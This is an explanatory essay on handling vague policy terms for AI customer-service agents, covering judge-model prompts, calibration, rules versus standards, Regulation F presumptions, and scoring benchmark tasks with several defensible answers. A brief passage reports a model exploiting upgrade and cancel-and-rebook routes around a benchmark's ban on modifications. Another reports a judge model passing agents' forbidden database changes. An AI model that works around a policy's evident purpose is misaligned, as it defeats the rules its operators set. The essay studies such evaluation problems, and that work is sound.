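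A school district in Iowa had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and asked ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case, since it contains passages that refer to sex. If the model answers only yes or no, the librarian never sees the reasons for and against removing it.

People and institutions also routinely settle on one interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. Models are cheap and widely available, so a model's choice applies on a huge scale. People tend to treat its output as the answer, whereas they might treat a colleague's view as one opinion. And a court or a company committee, unlike a model, has identifiable members who give reasons and whose decision others can challenge.

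The shop has to choose, because the agent either cancels the order or doesn't. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick an interpretation to be useful. Their objection applies more strongly to how the shop records the choice. If the judge can only answer yes or no, the shop's files will show that case 6 met the standard, just as case 1 did with its two emails and a call over two days. Nobody will notice that supervisors would have disagreed about case 6. Letting the judge answer "borderline" would preserve that information.

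He and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, treat disagreement between judges as something to reduce. One of their proposals is to leave the rule as it is and tell every judge to interpret it by the same method. They borrow the methods from law. Textualism follows the ordinary meaning of the words, and purposivism follows what the rule is for. They measure disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the judges says that the agent complied, the entropy is

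H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly.

Limiting judges to fewer methods of interpretation can increase disagreement in a particular case. The reasoning by He and colleagues that it can't holds on average at best. Suppose ten judges decide case 6. Six follow the wording and all say that two emails were an effort to reach the customer. The other four follow the purpose and split evenly. The vote is 8 to 2, which gives an entropy of 0.72. If the shop then tells all ten to follow the purpose and they also split evenly, the entropy rises to 1. In the researchers' experiments, too, not every such instruction reduced disagreement consistently.

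An instruction can also make the judges agree on a bad answer. If they follow only the wording, they might all accept the single email in case 2 because it arrived. A shop that wants a single method should therefore have the judges interpret this clause by its purpose, even if following the wording would produce more agreement.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues criticise He and colleagues for treating disagreement as noise when it can show that several positions are defensible. The judge models in that study disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity, and it would be odd to call every answer but one an error. A shop has more right to decide what its own clause means, but someone there should make that choice knowingly rather than adopt whichever interpretation makes the judges agree.

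### A prompt for case 6

This prompt is for a judge that acts before the cancellation. The times in the record are invented.

> **Task:** Decide whether the agent may cancel this order now.
>
> **Clause:** Before cancelling an order for failed payment, the agent must make a reasonable effort to reach the customer.
>
> **Purpose:** To give customers a chance to fix the payment before they lose the order, without making the shop hold the goods indefinitely.
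>
> **How to decide:** Ask whether a careful employee of this shop, with the agent's tools, would have done more before cancelling. A reply from the customer meets the requirement. Messages that the agent knew could not arrive do not count. Otherwise, weigh the number of attempts, the channels, the time between attempts, the time of day, what the customer stands to lose and how waiting would harm the shop. No single factor is decisive.
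>
> **Record:** Order value: $900. Payment failed: Tuesday, 9:58. First email: 10:00, delivered. Second email: 16:00, delivered. Replies: none. Phone number on file: yes. Calls: none. Request to cancel: 16:05.
>
> **Answer:** Using only the record, list the facts for and against cancelling, then choose one verdict.
>
> - MET: nearly every supervisor would accept this effort.
> - NOT MET: nearly every supervisor would reject it.
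> - BORDERLINE: careful supervisors could disagree.
>
> Unless the verdict is MET, name the next step the agent should take.

A good answer would be "borderline", with a phone call as the next step. The prompt puts the facts before the verdict so that the judge takes both sides into account. It defines the verdicts by what supervisors would say, so the shop can check them against real supervisors. It leaves out the shop's wish to clear unpaid orders quickly but includes the cost of waiting, which is relevant to the clause's purpose.

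The shop can score finished conversations with the same prompt, leaving out the line about the next step. The record should then stop at the cancellation, so that hindsight doesn't affect the verdict.

### Calibrating the judge

A sensible-looking prompt is no guarantee of sensible verdicts. The shop can test the judge as follows:

1. Collect about 100 past cases, including many that are close to the line. Remove anything that happened after the cancellation.
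2. Have at least three supervisors decide each case separately, and keep a record of every vote. A case on which they split is borderline and should stay that way in the file.
3. Use half of the cases to improve the prompt, and keep the other half for the final test.
4. Run the judge several times on each test case to see whether its verdict changes.
5. Where the supervisors were unanimous, count the judge's wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. Where they split, check how often it answers "borderline".
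6. Change one fact at a time. The verdict should not depend on the customer's name or on how politely she writes. It should sometimes change when the price falls from $900 to $15.

The fifth step needs two counts because a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the judge is biased toward approving or rejecting. Suppose the test contains 20 efforts that all the supervisors accepted and 20 that they all rejected, and the judge gets 36 of the 40 right, or 90%. If all four mistakes are wrong approvals, the judge approves a fifth of the inadequate efforts, and those customers lose their orders. Four wrong rejections would only have made the agent try again.

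A small test also leaves a lot of uncertainty. A judge that makes no mistakes on the 20 inadequate efforts could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%. The shop should therefore keep checking a random sample of verdicts after the judge goes into use. The sample should include approvals, because customers will rarely draw attention to those.

The sixth step is worth doing even if the judge's explanations are good. Raina and colleagues point out that the reasoning a model presents may not be what produced its decision. If the judge writes that the price was decisive but gives the same verdict when the price is changed to $15, the explanation is wrong.

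### The cost of relying on a judge

A numerical limit tells a customer in advance how long she has. If a judge model decides, the shop can't tell her, because it doesn't know either. Publishing the scoring guide would help a little, but she would still have to guess how the judge will weigh a $900 price against two emails.

The standard can also change without anyone changing the policy. When the vendor updates or withdraws the model, the new judge may assess reasonableness differently. The gap of about one point between Mistral's average and those of the other two judges shows how large such a change could be. The shop can reduce the risk by staying on a fixed version for as long as the vendor offers it and running every new version on the test cases before switching. If the new judge approves efforts that the old one rejected, someone has to decide which one applied the clause as the shop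 intended.

When supervisors disagree about case 6, the shop can see that its clause is open to interpretation. It can't see this from a judge model's consistent verdicts, and using a panel of judge models may not help if they all tend to read the clause the same way. The "borderline" verdict can expose some of the ambiguity, provided that the judge uses it when it should and someone reads those cases. The shop can also have supervisors decide a few cases each month without seeing the judge's verdicts.

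Finally, a judge model makes it unclear who is responsible for the standard. The supervisor can say that the judge approved the cancellation, the team that runs the judge can say that it only copied the clause into a prompt, and the vendor has never heard of the clause. A customer who lost a $900 order then has nobody to argue with. The shop can prevent this by naming one person to approve the scoring guide and answer for its results, and by letting customers appeal to someone with the authority to overrule the judge. The person hearing the appeal should decide the case before seeing the judge's verdict, since otherwise the appeal may only repeat it.

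## Choosing among the methods and combining them

Kaplow compares the cost of writing a rule with the cost of applying a standard, and a company can use his analysis to decide which of its clauses should specify a number.

### Writing costs and application costs

Suppose the invented shop can spend $12,000 to replace "reasonable effort" with a number, which a program then applies for almost nothing. Or it can keep the term, spend $500 on guidance, and pay a supervisor $3 to read each log before the agent cancels. Or it can use a judge model, which costs $3,000 to set up and test and then one cent per case, about what PolicyGuard's judge cost per conversation.

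| Method | Setup | Each case | 100 cases a year | 100,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, applied by a program | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Open term, applied by supervisors | $500 | $3 | $800 | $300,500 |
| Open term, applied by a judge model | $3,000 | $0.01 | $3,001 | $4,000 |

The last two columns show the first year's cost. The number becomes cheaper than the supervisors after about 3,800 cases, which would take about 38 years at 100 cases a year. With 100,000 cases in the first year, the supervisors cost 25 times as much as the number.

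The judge model weakens this argument for numbers because it costs a third as much as the number in a year with 100,000 cases, and the number becomes cheaper only above 900,000. But the table leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose each wrongly cancelled order costs the shop and the customer $8, and using the judge leads to one more wrongly cancelled order per hundred cases than using the number. In a year with 100,000 cases, the extra mistakes would cost $8,000, the same amount the shop saved by choosing the judge.

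The table also leaves out the customer's side. Kaplow (1997) argues in *General Characteristics of Rules* that people comply better with rules because they can easily find out in advance what a rule requires. A refinement in a standard affects their conduct only if they can predict it. The shop's agent can ask the judge before each cancellation instead of predicting the ruling, but the customer can't ask and has to guess how long she has.

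One reason to prefer a standard is that it can take every fact into account. Kaplow doubts that standards do this in practice, because nobody spends unlimited time on an ordinary dispute. A supervisor with sixty logs to read may just count the emails, in which case a rule with four conditions would distinguish between cases more finely than the standard. A judge model can read the whole log for a cent, so time is no longer the problem, but the model may still give the facts the wrong weight.

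The comparison depends on how often the same situation recurs, which can differ from how often the clause applies. In Kaplow's example of hazardous waste, many small dry cleaners use the same fluids, so it makes sense to specify in advance how they may dispose of them. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, writing a rule may take more work than it saves. The shop's 100,000 failed payments might include 80,000 with an expired card, a working email address and an order under $100, and only a dozen in which the customer was in hospital. The shop therefore has good reason to specify a number for the common situation and keep the open term for the rest.

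Stumpff Morrison (2013), in *Case Law, Systematic Law, and a Very Modest Suggestion*, recommends that legislation keep a vague standard as the default and add fixed outcomes for the situations most likely to arise. Lawyers call a provision with a fixed outcome a safe harbor if that outcome is compliance. University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) gives the example of E-Verify, a US government system for checking whether a new employee is allowed to work. Passing the check counts as compliance, but an employee can also prove her right to work in other ways, such as with a green card.

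The law professor Susan Morse warns in the same article that safe harbors do not protect everyone. If two attempts over 24 hours were always sufficient, the rule would protect the team that runs the agent but not the customer in hospital.

### Seven calls in seven days

US debt collection law uses numbers that other facts can override. It addresses the opposite of the shop's problem, since debt collectors tend to contact people too much. Regulation F, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), contains two open-textured bans, one on any conduct "the natural consequence of which is to harass, oppress, or abuse any person" and one on repeated or continuous calls made with intent to annoy, abuse or harass.

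The CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* adds numbers to the ban on repeated calls. A collector gets a presumption of compliance if it meets two conditions for a particular debt:

- It calls the person no more than seven times within seven consecutive days.
- It does not call within seven days of a phone conversation with them about the debt, counting the day of the conversation as the first.

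A collector that exceeds either limit is presumed to be in violation, but evidence can overturn that presumption.

The CFPB first proposed fixed limits on calls, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The CFPB’s Final Collections Rule* (2020). The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues Final Rule to Implement Fair Debt Collection* attributes the presumption to feedback, which included more than 14,000 comments. As a result, there is no absolute cap on calls, as insideARM's *CFPB Releases Reg F Guidance* notes.

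In ordinary cases the number works much like a cap. Without other evidence, a collector's calls comply if it has called six times in a week but not if it has called eight times. The presumptions matter when someone can point to an unusual fact, and they determine who has to prove it.

Under a fixed limit of seven calls a week, a collector could make all seven in one day. The official commentary describes a collector that calls once on Wednesday and six times on Friday. This collector is presumed to comply, but the concentration of calls on Friday may overturn the presumption. Seven calls within one day, or two unanswered calls within five minutes, would also count against a collector. A presumption that can be overturned avoids the flaw that let the three quick calls in case 3 pass a rule of "at least two attempts". It also leaves some uncertainty, because a collector that calls three times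 on Monday and four times on Thursday can't be sure the presumption will hold.

A fixed limit would also forbid some useful calls. In another official example, a collector and a consumer are discussing settlement terms when the call drops, and the collector calls back immediately. The second call exceeds the limit on calls after a conversation, but it spares the consumer from repeating everything to someone else and keeps the settlement from stalling for a week. The collector may therefore be able to overturn the presumption of a violation.

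This exception applies to calls that help the consumer avoid a "demonstrably negative effect", provided that the collector did not control the effect and time was short. People can disagree about what qualifies, but the commentary excludes calls about a "one-time only" discount that expires tomorrow when the collector could offer the same discount all month, because the collector invented the urgency.

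A numerical threshold for calls covers only calls. If a collector makes seven unanswered calls in a week and also sends many unsolicited emails, the calls are still presumed compliant, but together with the emails they probably amount to harassment, which violates the general ban. The CFPB keeps that ban in force to cover such combinations, as well as conduct that has no numerical threshold, such as sending numerous text messages a day. But it doesn't say how many emails would be safe, so a collector that uses both channels has to judge for itself.

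The lists of factors that can overturn a presumption are also open, so a fact that nobody foresaw can count. But neither side can be sure it has anticipated everything the other might raise.

The counting rules are more exact. A call counts if the phone rings and nobody answers, but not if the line is busy. If the number turns out to belong to someone else, earlier calls to it don't count as calls to the consumer. These definitions settle the kind of question that led 52 programmers to write such different programs for one speed limit. But the limit of seven applies to each debt rather than to each person, so a collector can make 21 unanswered calls in a week to someone with three debts and still be presumed to comply.

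Elsewhere in the same rulemaking, the CFPB replaced an open-textured term with a number. Its proposal gave consumers a "reasonable period" to opt out of a collector's emails. Consumer advocates and some companies asked for a definition, and the CFPB agreed that leaving the period open could create legal uncertainty and make it harder for consumers to enforce their rights. It settled on at least 35 days, allowing 30 to decide and five for the post. A fixed number suits this clause better than the one on calls because the only question is how long people need to reply. Whether calls amount to harassment depends on their timing, their content and what the person has already told the collector.

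### Three versions of a returns policy

There is little direct evidence on how agents respond to different ways of making a policy more definite. In the closest test, Borkakoty and colleagues ran 80 of their product-return scenarios under three versions of the instructions. The first left the policy unchanged, the second added text clarifying the ambiguous clauses, and the third added a hard rule to the agent's prompt that dictated the outcome of the case. The agent's persona and the simulated customer's model stayed the same.

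A judge model scored the conversations on four dimensions, including how well the policy supported the agent's conduct. Clarification improved 14 of the 16 average scores, one for each of four models on each dimension. Policy adherence rose by 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaged across the models, the hard rule did worse than clarification on every dimension. The researchers attribute this to the way a fixed directive can force an outcome that contradicts the model's own reasoning. They report that the hard rule helped models that tend to comply and harmed those that reason from context.

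This result does not count against numeric thresholds. For a kettle that a customer boiled once, a clarification might be "one test use still counts as unused", while a hard rule of this kind might be "give a partial refund". A threshold such as "at least 24 hours" is like the clarification, because it defines a term and leaves the agent to apply it. The paper describes the clarified version as giving the agent "a deterministic rule for each ambiguity". The experiment also tested text in a prompt, so it is no evidence against a limit in the tool's code, which the model cannot override.

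The experiment did not compare numbers with lists of examples, or test a judge that can block an action. The scores also don't measure whether the models began to agree with one another. A clearer policy might raise the score for policy adherence simply because it makes any decision easier to justify. The results still give the shop a reason to define what an effort must achieve before dictating outcomes.

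### A combined rule for the invented clause

The shop can borrow the structure of Regulation F and add a judge model and a supervisor:

> Before cancelling an order for failed payment, the agent must make a reasonable effort to reach the customer, so that they have a chance to fix the payment.
>
> 1. The effort is presumed enough if the customer has replied, or if the agent has used two channels and at least 24 hours have passed since its first attempt.
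> 2. The effort is presumed too little if the customer has not replied and less than three hours have passed since the first attempt. Messages and calls that the agent knows cannot arrive do not count as attempts.
> 3. An effort that meets point 1 may still be too little if, for example, the customer asked for more time, the agent knew of a reason the customer could not respond, or the agent tried only at night.
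> 4. An effort that falls under point 2 may still be enough if, for example, the customer asked to cancel, or a deadline that the shop did not create makes waiting pointless.
> 5. A judge model decides all other cases, and any case in which point 3 or 4 may apply.
> 6. If the order is worth more than $500 and the customer has not asked to cancel, a supervisor must approve the cancellation.

The shop could base the two times on its supervisors' votes on past cases. Suppose none of them accepted a wait of less than four hours, and none rejected an effort that used two channels with a wait of more than 20 hours. The shop then chooses three and 24 hours to leave a margin on each side.

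Point 4 excludes deadlines that the shop created, for the same reason that the regulator excludes the false discount. A customer who ordered flowers for this evening has a real deadline, but the agent can't cancel early just because the warehouse manager wants the shelf cleared by five.

A consumer who receives seven calls in a day from a debt collector knows about them and can complain, but the shop's customer may not know that her order is about to be cancelled, so she can't tell anyone that she is in hospital. The shop can have the judge model search the record for facts that would help her before every cancellation, even when the effort is presumed to be enough. At one cent each, 100,000 searches cost $1,000. It is also easier to judge whether the record mentions a request for more time than whether an effort was reasonable, and the first question is closer to the procedural checks for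 which PolicyGuard provides good evidence.

The table applies the combined rule to the six cases, assuming that the first five concern $60 orders and that the records contain no other relevant facts.

| Case | Starting point | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two emails and a call over 48 hours | Presumed enough | The agent may cancel |
| 2. One email, one hour | Presumed too little | The tool blocks the cancellation |
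| 3. Three calls in ten minutes | Presumed too little | The tool blocks the cancellation |
| 4. Two emails to a dead address | Presumed too little, since neither email is an attempt | The tool blocks the cancellation, and the agent looks for another way to reach the customer |
| 5. One message, answered | Presumed enough | The judge checks whether the customer asked for more time. If not, the agent may cancel |
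| 6. Two emails over six hours, $900 order | Neither presumption applies | The judge asks for a phone call and a longer wait, and then a supervisor decides |

In case 6, suppose the agent sent its first email at 10:00 on Tuesday and asks to cancel just after 16:00. The judge answers "borderline" and names a phone call as the next step. The agent phones, gets no answer and waits until 10:00 on Wednesday. It has now used two channels over 24 hours, so its effort is presumed sufficient, but the case goes to a supervisor because of the price. She can approve the cancellation or allow another day.

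The combined rule also handles three cases that defeated the longest version of the numeric rule:

- If flowers are due tomorrow morning, and the agent has made two calls and sent an email over four hours this afternoon, the judge can take the deadline into account.
- If a customer replies that her new card will arrive on Friday, she has asked for more time, so the agent can't cancel at once.
- If a customer has given only an email address, the agent can never use two channels, but the judge can accept several emails over a few days.

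The shop would still have to test the combined rule on cases that its drafter did not have in mind.

### When a person should decide

Transferring a case to a person is the most cautious action an agent can take, and it tends to score well in evaluations. In the experiments by Borkakoty and colleagues, conversations that ended in a transfer had final policy adherence scores at or near the top for all four models. Scores fell further from their early levels in conversations that ended in a refund. When the human annotators listed plausible outcomes, they agreed most often on a transfer and a full refund.

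These results don't show that transfers serve customers best. A transfer is easy to justify under almost any policy because it leaves the question undecided. An agent that transferred every customer might score well on policy adherence, but the shop would again pay $3 or more for each case.

The shop should therefore have supervisors review only cases where a mistake is expensive. Suppose 2,000 of its 100,000 failed payments concern orders above $500. Reviewing them costs $6,000 a year. If each order saved is worth $80, the review breaks even if it saves 75 orders, or just under 4% of those reviewed.

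The shop could give the agent a tool that sends a supervisor one question with the relevant part of the log, such as "May I cancel this $900 order after two emails and a call over 24 hours?" In τ-bench, the agent must instead hand over the whole conversation. The order should stay open until the supervisor answers, and the shop needs a deadline so that it does not hold the goods indefinitely. The message should leave out the judge's verdict.

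A supervisor has the authority to decide how much inconvenience the shop should accept for a $900 order, even though she doesn't make a borderline case any clearer. The customer can also ask her for her reasons.

The combined design costs more than any of its automated parts. For 100,000 cases, the shop pays $12,000 for the numbers, $3,000 to set up the judge, $1,000 to run it and $6,000 for supervisors, a first-year total of $22,000. The judge alone would cost $4,000. If the reviews of expensive orders pay for themselves, the design has to recover the remaining $12,000 difference by saving 1,500 ordinary orders, at $8 each, that the judge alone would have cancelled, unless the shop also values being able to tell customers how long they have.

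With 100 cases a year, the design makes no sense. It would cost over $15,000, while supervisors could decide every case for $800.

### The borders of the middle zone

A philosopher of vagueness may object that this design only moves the problem, because "clearly enough" has borderline cases too. It seems arbitrary to send an effort of 23 hours and 59 minutes to the judge but not one of 24 hours.

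The objection is correct about the language, but the design does not depend on finding the exact point at which an effort becomes clearly sufficient. Stumpff Morrison compares rules to fractals, shapes like coastlines whose borders are infinitely complicated. A surveyor can keep a plot on dry land without mapping every inlet by putting the fence some way inland. The shop does the same by setting its threshold at 24 hours, although its supervisors stopped disagreeing at 20. This puts some clear cases in the middle zone, where the usual cost is a one-cent check.

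A sharp line also does less harm when it separates two procedures than when it separates two outcomes. Under a plain 24-hour limit, one minute can decide whether the customer keeps her order. Under the combined rule, that minute decides only whether the judge has to assess the whole effort, and a sensible judge will nearly always accept an effort that is a minute short. The remaining risk is that the shop sets the numbers badly. If it had chosen six hours as clearly enough, many doubtful cancellations would go through after the judge had checked only for special facts.

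This reply does not remove the vagueness in the middle zone. The judge still has to separate "met" from "borderline", and someone has to decide whether a customer who mentioned a busy week had asked for more time, so similar customers will sometimes get different answers. Stumpff Morrison claims only that fixed outcomes for common situations may reduce the number of hard cases, but that would help a lot if 80,000 of the shop's cases are routine.

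The shop can also shrink the middle zone as it learns from its cases. Kaplow describes a precedent as the partial conversion of a standard into a rule. If supervisors keep accepting three emails over three days when a customer has no phone number on file, the shop can add that to the efforts presumed to be enough. Kaplow also asks why a legal system should wait for such cases to arise one by one when a study could answer the question sooner. The shop can run such a study by writing thirty versions of the email-only case, varying the number of emails and the wait, and having its supervisors decide them all in an afternoon.

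### What each method keeps and loses

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined term | Any fact can count, and drafting costs nothing | Consistency between runs and between models |
| Number | The same result for the same log, which customers can predict and check | Every fact outside the measure |
| List of examples with reasons | Facts that no number captures, and the shop's reasons for caring about them | A fixed measure of similarity, so different models may follow different examples |
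| Judge model | Attention to the whole record at a low price | Advance notice for customers, and a standard that the shop can easily inspect |
| Supervisor | Authority to decide, and someone who can answer for the decision | Speed and low cost |
| Combined rule | Predictable answers in common cases and judgment in unusual ones | Simplicity, since the shop has to maintain and test every part |

A shop can use different methods for different clauses. The time limit for returning a kettle is a single quantity, so a number such as 30 days is enough. Whether the kettle is unused depends on several things that have no common unit, such as limescale, scratches and a missing seal, so a list of examples with reasons works better. The EU's list of extraordinary circumstances similarly covers events as different as wars and bird strikes.

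For "appropriate compensation", the shop could combine a formula with a supervisor's judgment. The agent would pay the rise in the price of the goods, up to $50, and ask a supervisor about anything larger. The customer in case 2 would get her $12 at once. If she also says that the missing order was a birthday present and asks for another $100, the agent would refer only that request to the supervisor.

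## Scoring an agent when more than one answer is defensible

Companies and researchers usually measure how well an agent follows a policy by giving it test tasks and counting how many it gets right. This works if each task has one right answer, but Case 6, with two emails over six hours about a $900 order, has more than one defensible answer. A test that accepts only "reasonable" or only "not reasonable" for that case partly measures whether the agent shares the test writer's opinion.

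### How an answer key scores a run

τ²-bench keeps the database check that Yao and colleagues designed for τ-bench. After the conversation, a program compares the company's database with the one that the actions in the task's answer key would have produced. Depending on the task, it may also check whether the agent told the customer certain facts or took particular steps. A run that fails any of the task's checks scores 0.

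The method costs little to run and always gives the same run the same score. An agent that cancels the wrong booking fails even if it is polite. But the method gives no credit for a second acceptable outcome. If the policy supports both a refund and a refusal, and the answer key contains only the refund, every refusal counts as an error.

### Seven airline tasks

To measure how much this affects scores, Cao had GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempt 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. The audit found that the policy supported more than one answer in seven of the airline tasks.

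| Model | Success on the seven affected tasks | Success on the other 43 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-5 was the worst model on the seven affected tasks, though it was the best on the others. Leaving those seven out widens its lead over Kimi from 12.5 to 16.2 percentage points. Cao argues that if these tasks were merely difficult, the strongest model should have lost the least.

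Results on the affected tasks also varied more between repeated attempts. If a model succeeds in a share p of its four attempts at a task, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0 when all four attempts agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.110 on the affected tasks and 0.068 on the others.

These averages probably overstate the effect. A task could count as affected only if at least one run had failed it, while the other 43 could include tasks that every model always passed. This selection alone lowers the affected group's success rate and tends to raise its variance. Each model's result also comes from only 28 runs, and seven of Kimi's 16 failures were runs that stopped because of tool errors or missing data. The individual conversations are better evidence than the averages.

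### A certificate for a delayed flight

The dispute over Noah Muller's certificate came from the airline's compensation clause. If a customer with a delayed flight wants to change or cancel the booking, the agent can offer $50 per passenger as a gesture "after" checking the facts and making the change. It is unclear whether "after" makes the change a condition for the offer or only describes the usual order of events.

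The same clause governs the task of Ethan Martin, who complains about a delay on a booking for three people. The original key requires a $150 certificate and no change to the booking, and all 12 runs failed. GPT-5 withheld the certificate in three of its four attempts. In the other, it concluded that it had to change the booking before it could send a certificate, so it changed Martin's flights and then sent him $150. It had taken every action in the key, but it scored 0 because the changed flights made the database differ from the approved one. Mistral once sent a certificate without changing anything, but for $50, which is the wrong amount on either reading.

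Later reviewers have mostly read the clause as GPT-5 did. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) corrected the original benchmark's tasks and treated Martin's certificate as a plain error in the answer key, because he had not changed or cancelled anything.

The original key also required something that the policy only permits. Under the clause, the agent "can" offer a certificate as a gesture, so withholding one breaks no rule under either reading of "after". GPT-5 withheld the certificate in all four attempts at Muller's task, so it scored 0 out of 4.

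### Why the shop's tasks were unaffected

Cao found two gaps in the simulated shop's policy, but neither affected any of the 1,368 runs there, because the tools reject further changes to an order the agent has already modified. The database therefore ends up the same under either reading of the policy, and a single approved answer is enough. The shop's tools contain 32 such checks, compared with 18 in the airline's. An airline booking also keeps its status after a change, so an agent can upgrade a ticket and then change the flights.

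A tool can close a gap in this way only if a program can check the disputed condition. The invented shop's cancellation tool can't check whether an effort was reasonable. Different readings of that clause leave the database in different states, with the order either cancelled or still open.

### What carries over to vague terms

In most of the seven tasks, the policy either lacks a rule or has clauses that conflict, and none of the tasks depends on a vague term such as "reasonable". In two tasks, it is unclear whether an agent may cancel and rebook a ticket that it may not change. In two others, one clause forbids changes to basic economy flights while another lets passengers upgrade any ticket, and the policy doesn't specify whether an upgraded ticket can then be changed. In a fifth, a business-class passenger complains about a delay without asking to change or cancel, and the policy doesn't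 make clear whether the agent should offer her anything. In the remaining two, Muller's and Martin's, the policy's wording is ambiguous.

The problem with the answer key also applies to vague terms. If a competent employee could defend either of two outcomes, a key that accepts only one will mark some defensible conduct as wrong, no matter why the policy is unclear.

Vague terms are harder to score than ambiguous clauses or gaps in a policy. An ambiguous clause has a few possible readings, and each usually settles the case. "Reasonable effort" has no such short list, since it could require a wait of 6 hours, 24 hours or anything in between. When a policy doesn't address a case, the company can add a sentence that does, and a single answer key is then enough. A vague term will keep producing borderline cases, so the scoring method will always have to allow for them.

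### Repairing the tasks or the policy

In 2026, the company Sierra released τ³-bench, a revision of the benchmark that Yao and colleagues created. Sierra took many of the corrections from Amazon's audit and from proposals by users, including Anthropic. Cao compared the files and found changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven affected ones. The wording of the airline's policy did not change.

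The maintainers instead changed the customers' instructions or the keys. Muller, for example, now refuses to change or cancel his booking. For the dispute about upgrades, they settled two tasks in opposite ways:

- Ivan Rossi wants a nonstop flight but holds a basic economy ticket. His new instructions tell him to ask for an upgrade first and then for the new flight, and the key approves both.
- A passenger with a family emergency also wants to change a basic economy flight. Her new instructions forbid her to accept an upgrade, and the key requires the agent to refuse the change.

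Cao calls these opposite positions on the same clause, but both are consistent with a rule that the agent may use an upgrade to get around the ban if the customer asks for it. Cao proposes adding almost exactly that rule to the policy. Without it, both the agent and the next person who writes an answer key have to guess what the agent should do when a customer neither requests nor refuses an upgrade.

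There is some evidence that repairing the policy works. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, kept finding the upgrade route and the cancel-and-rebook route in this benchmark. It lost points for both because the answer keys listed refusal as the correct response. When Anthropic stated in the policy that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using either route. Rewriting a customer's instructions cannot change the agent's conduct in this way.

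Anthropic also corrected errors in the tasks and the scoring, including those caused by the gaps. The corrections changed how its models compared:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 tied, and Opus 4.1 scored seven points lower. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 led by about ten points, and Opus 4.1 caught up with Sonnet 4.5. The original scores would have misled a company that used them to choose between these models.

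Repairing the policy once is therefore better than repairing each task when the policy is silent, contradictory or ambiguous. The repair covers future tasks as well as existing ones, and it also helps real customers. Repairing a single task makes sense when the task itself is faulty, for instance when its answer key contains the wrong passenger's name. Neither repair is enough for case 6, because "reasonable" is vague.

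### Four ways to score an open case

The simplest option is to exclude tasks with more than one defensible answer. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page on a public leaderboard for AI agents, describes a version of τ-bench's airline tasks that leaves out the 24 with known faults, such as wrong answer keys and unclear instructions. The highest accuracy on the leaderboard is 83.1% on the remaining 26 tasks, compared with 58.8% on Princeton HAL's full set of 50.

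Excluding a faulty task is right, but excluding tasks with more than one defensible answer would remove the cases that test how an agent handles an open-textured term. It would also discard real mistakes. In the task about the business-class passenger, Mistral twice offered compensation after accepting her false claim to be a gold member, which was an error under any reading of the clause.

A test can instead accept a set of outcomes. Cuadron and colleagues did this for a few tasks. In one, the customer books a flight that includes free luggage, and the corrected answer key accepts a booking with either no bags or three. The program checks whether the final database matches any accepted outcome. Each outcome must be complete, so that an agent cannot pass by issuing the certificate that one reading calls for in the wrong amount.

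The people who build the set should mark every outcome they find reasonable instead of choosing a favourite. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls this response set elicitation and shows that a forced choice can capture less information. Suppose five supervisors split three to two on case 6. They might all consider both answers acceptable, or three might insist on one and two on the other. The vote is the same in both situations, but only in the first would everyone accept either answer from the agent.

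This option fails when nobody can list the acceptable outcomes. "Appropriate compensation" might be any voucher from $5 to $40, free delivery, or a discount on the next order. In such cases, a judge can score the agent's justification instead. Borkakoty and colleagues did this in DRIP-R, replacing τ²-bench's pass-or-fail result with ratings on several scales. Their policy-adherence rating measures whether the agent can justify how it used the policy, not whether the outcome was correct.

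A fluent agent may find a justification for almost anything, and a judge model may accept it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a judge model pass or fail 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. Faulty answer keys may explain part of that disagreement. However, human annotators found 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, and the judge passed at least ten of them. A simple program caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had changed the database when the task called for no change. A shop should therefore use such a check to catch clear violations, and score justifications only for outcomes that pass it.

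The last option is to score every run under each defensible reading and report all the results. This takes more work, but it shows how much of an agent's score depends on interpretation.

### Lenient and strict scores

Two scores can summarise an agent's results when a policy has several defensible readings. The **lenient score** is the share of runs that are correct on at least one of those readings, and the **strict score** is the share that are correct on all of them.

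Suppose the shop gives its agent the $900 order from case 6 ten times and lets it decide when to cancel. Before the test, the supervisors agree on three defensible readings of "reasonable effort" for this order:

- **Reading A:** two delivered messages over six hours are enough.
- **Reading B:** the agent must also phone the customer.
- **Reading C:** the agent must send two delivered messages and wait at least 24 hours, but need not phone.

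| What the agent did before cancelling | Runs | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One email, one hour | 2 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Two emails over 6 hours | 3 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Two emails and a call over 6 hours | 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Two emails over 24 hours | 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Two emails and a call over 24 hours | 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Runs that pass** | **10 in total** | **8** | **4** | **4** |

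Eight of the ten runs pass on at least one reading, so the lenient score is 80%. Three pass on every reading, so the strict score is 30%. A test that accepted only one reading would have given a score of 80% or 40%, depending on which reading its author preferred.

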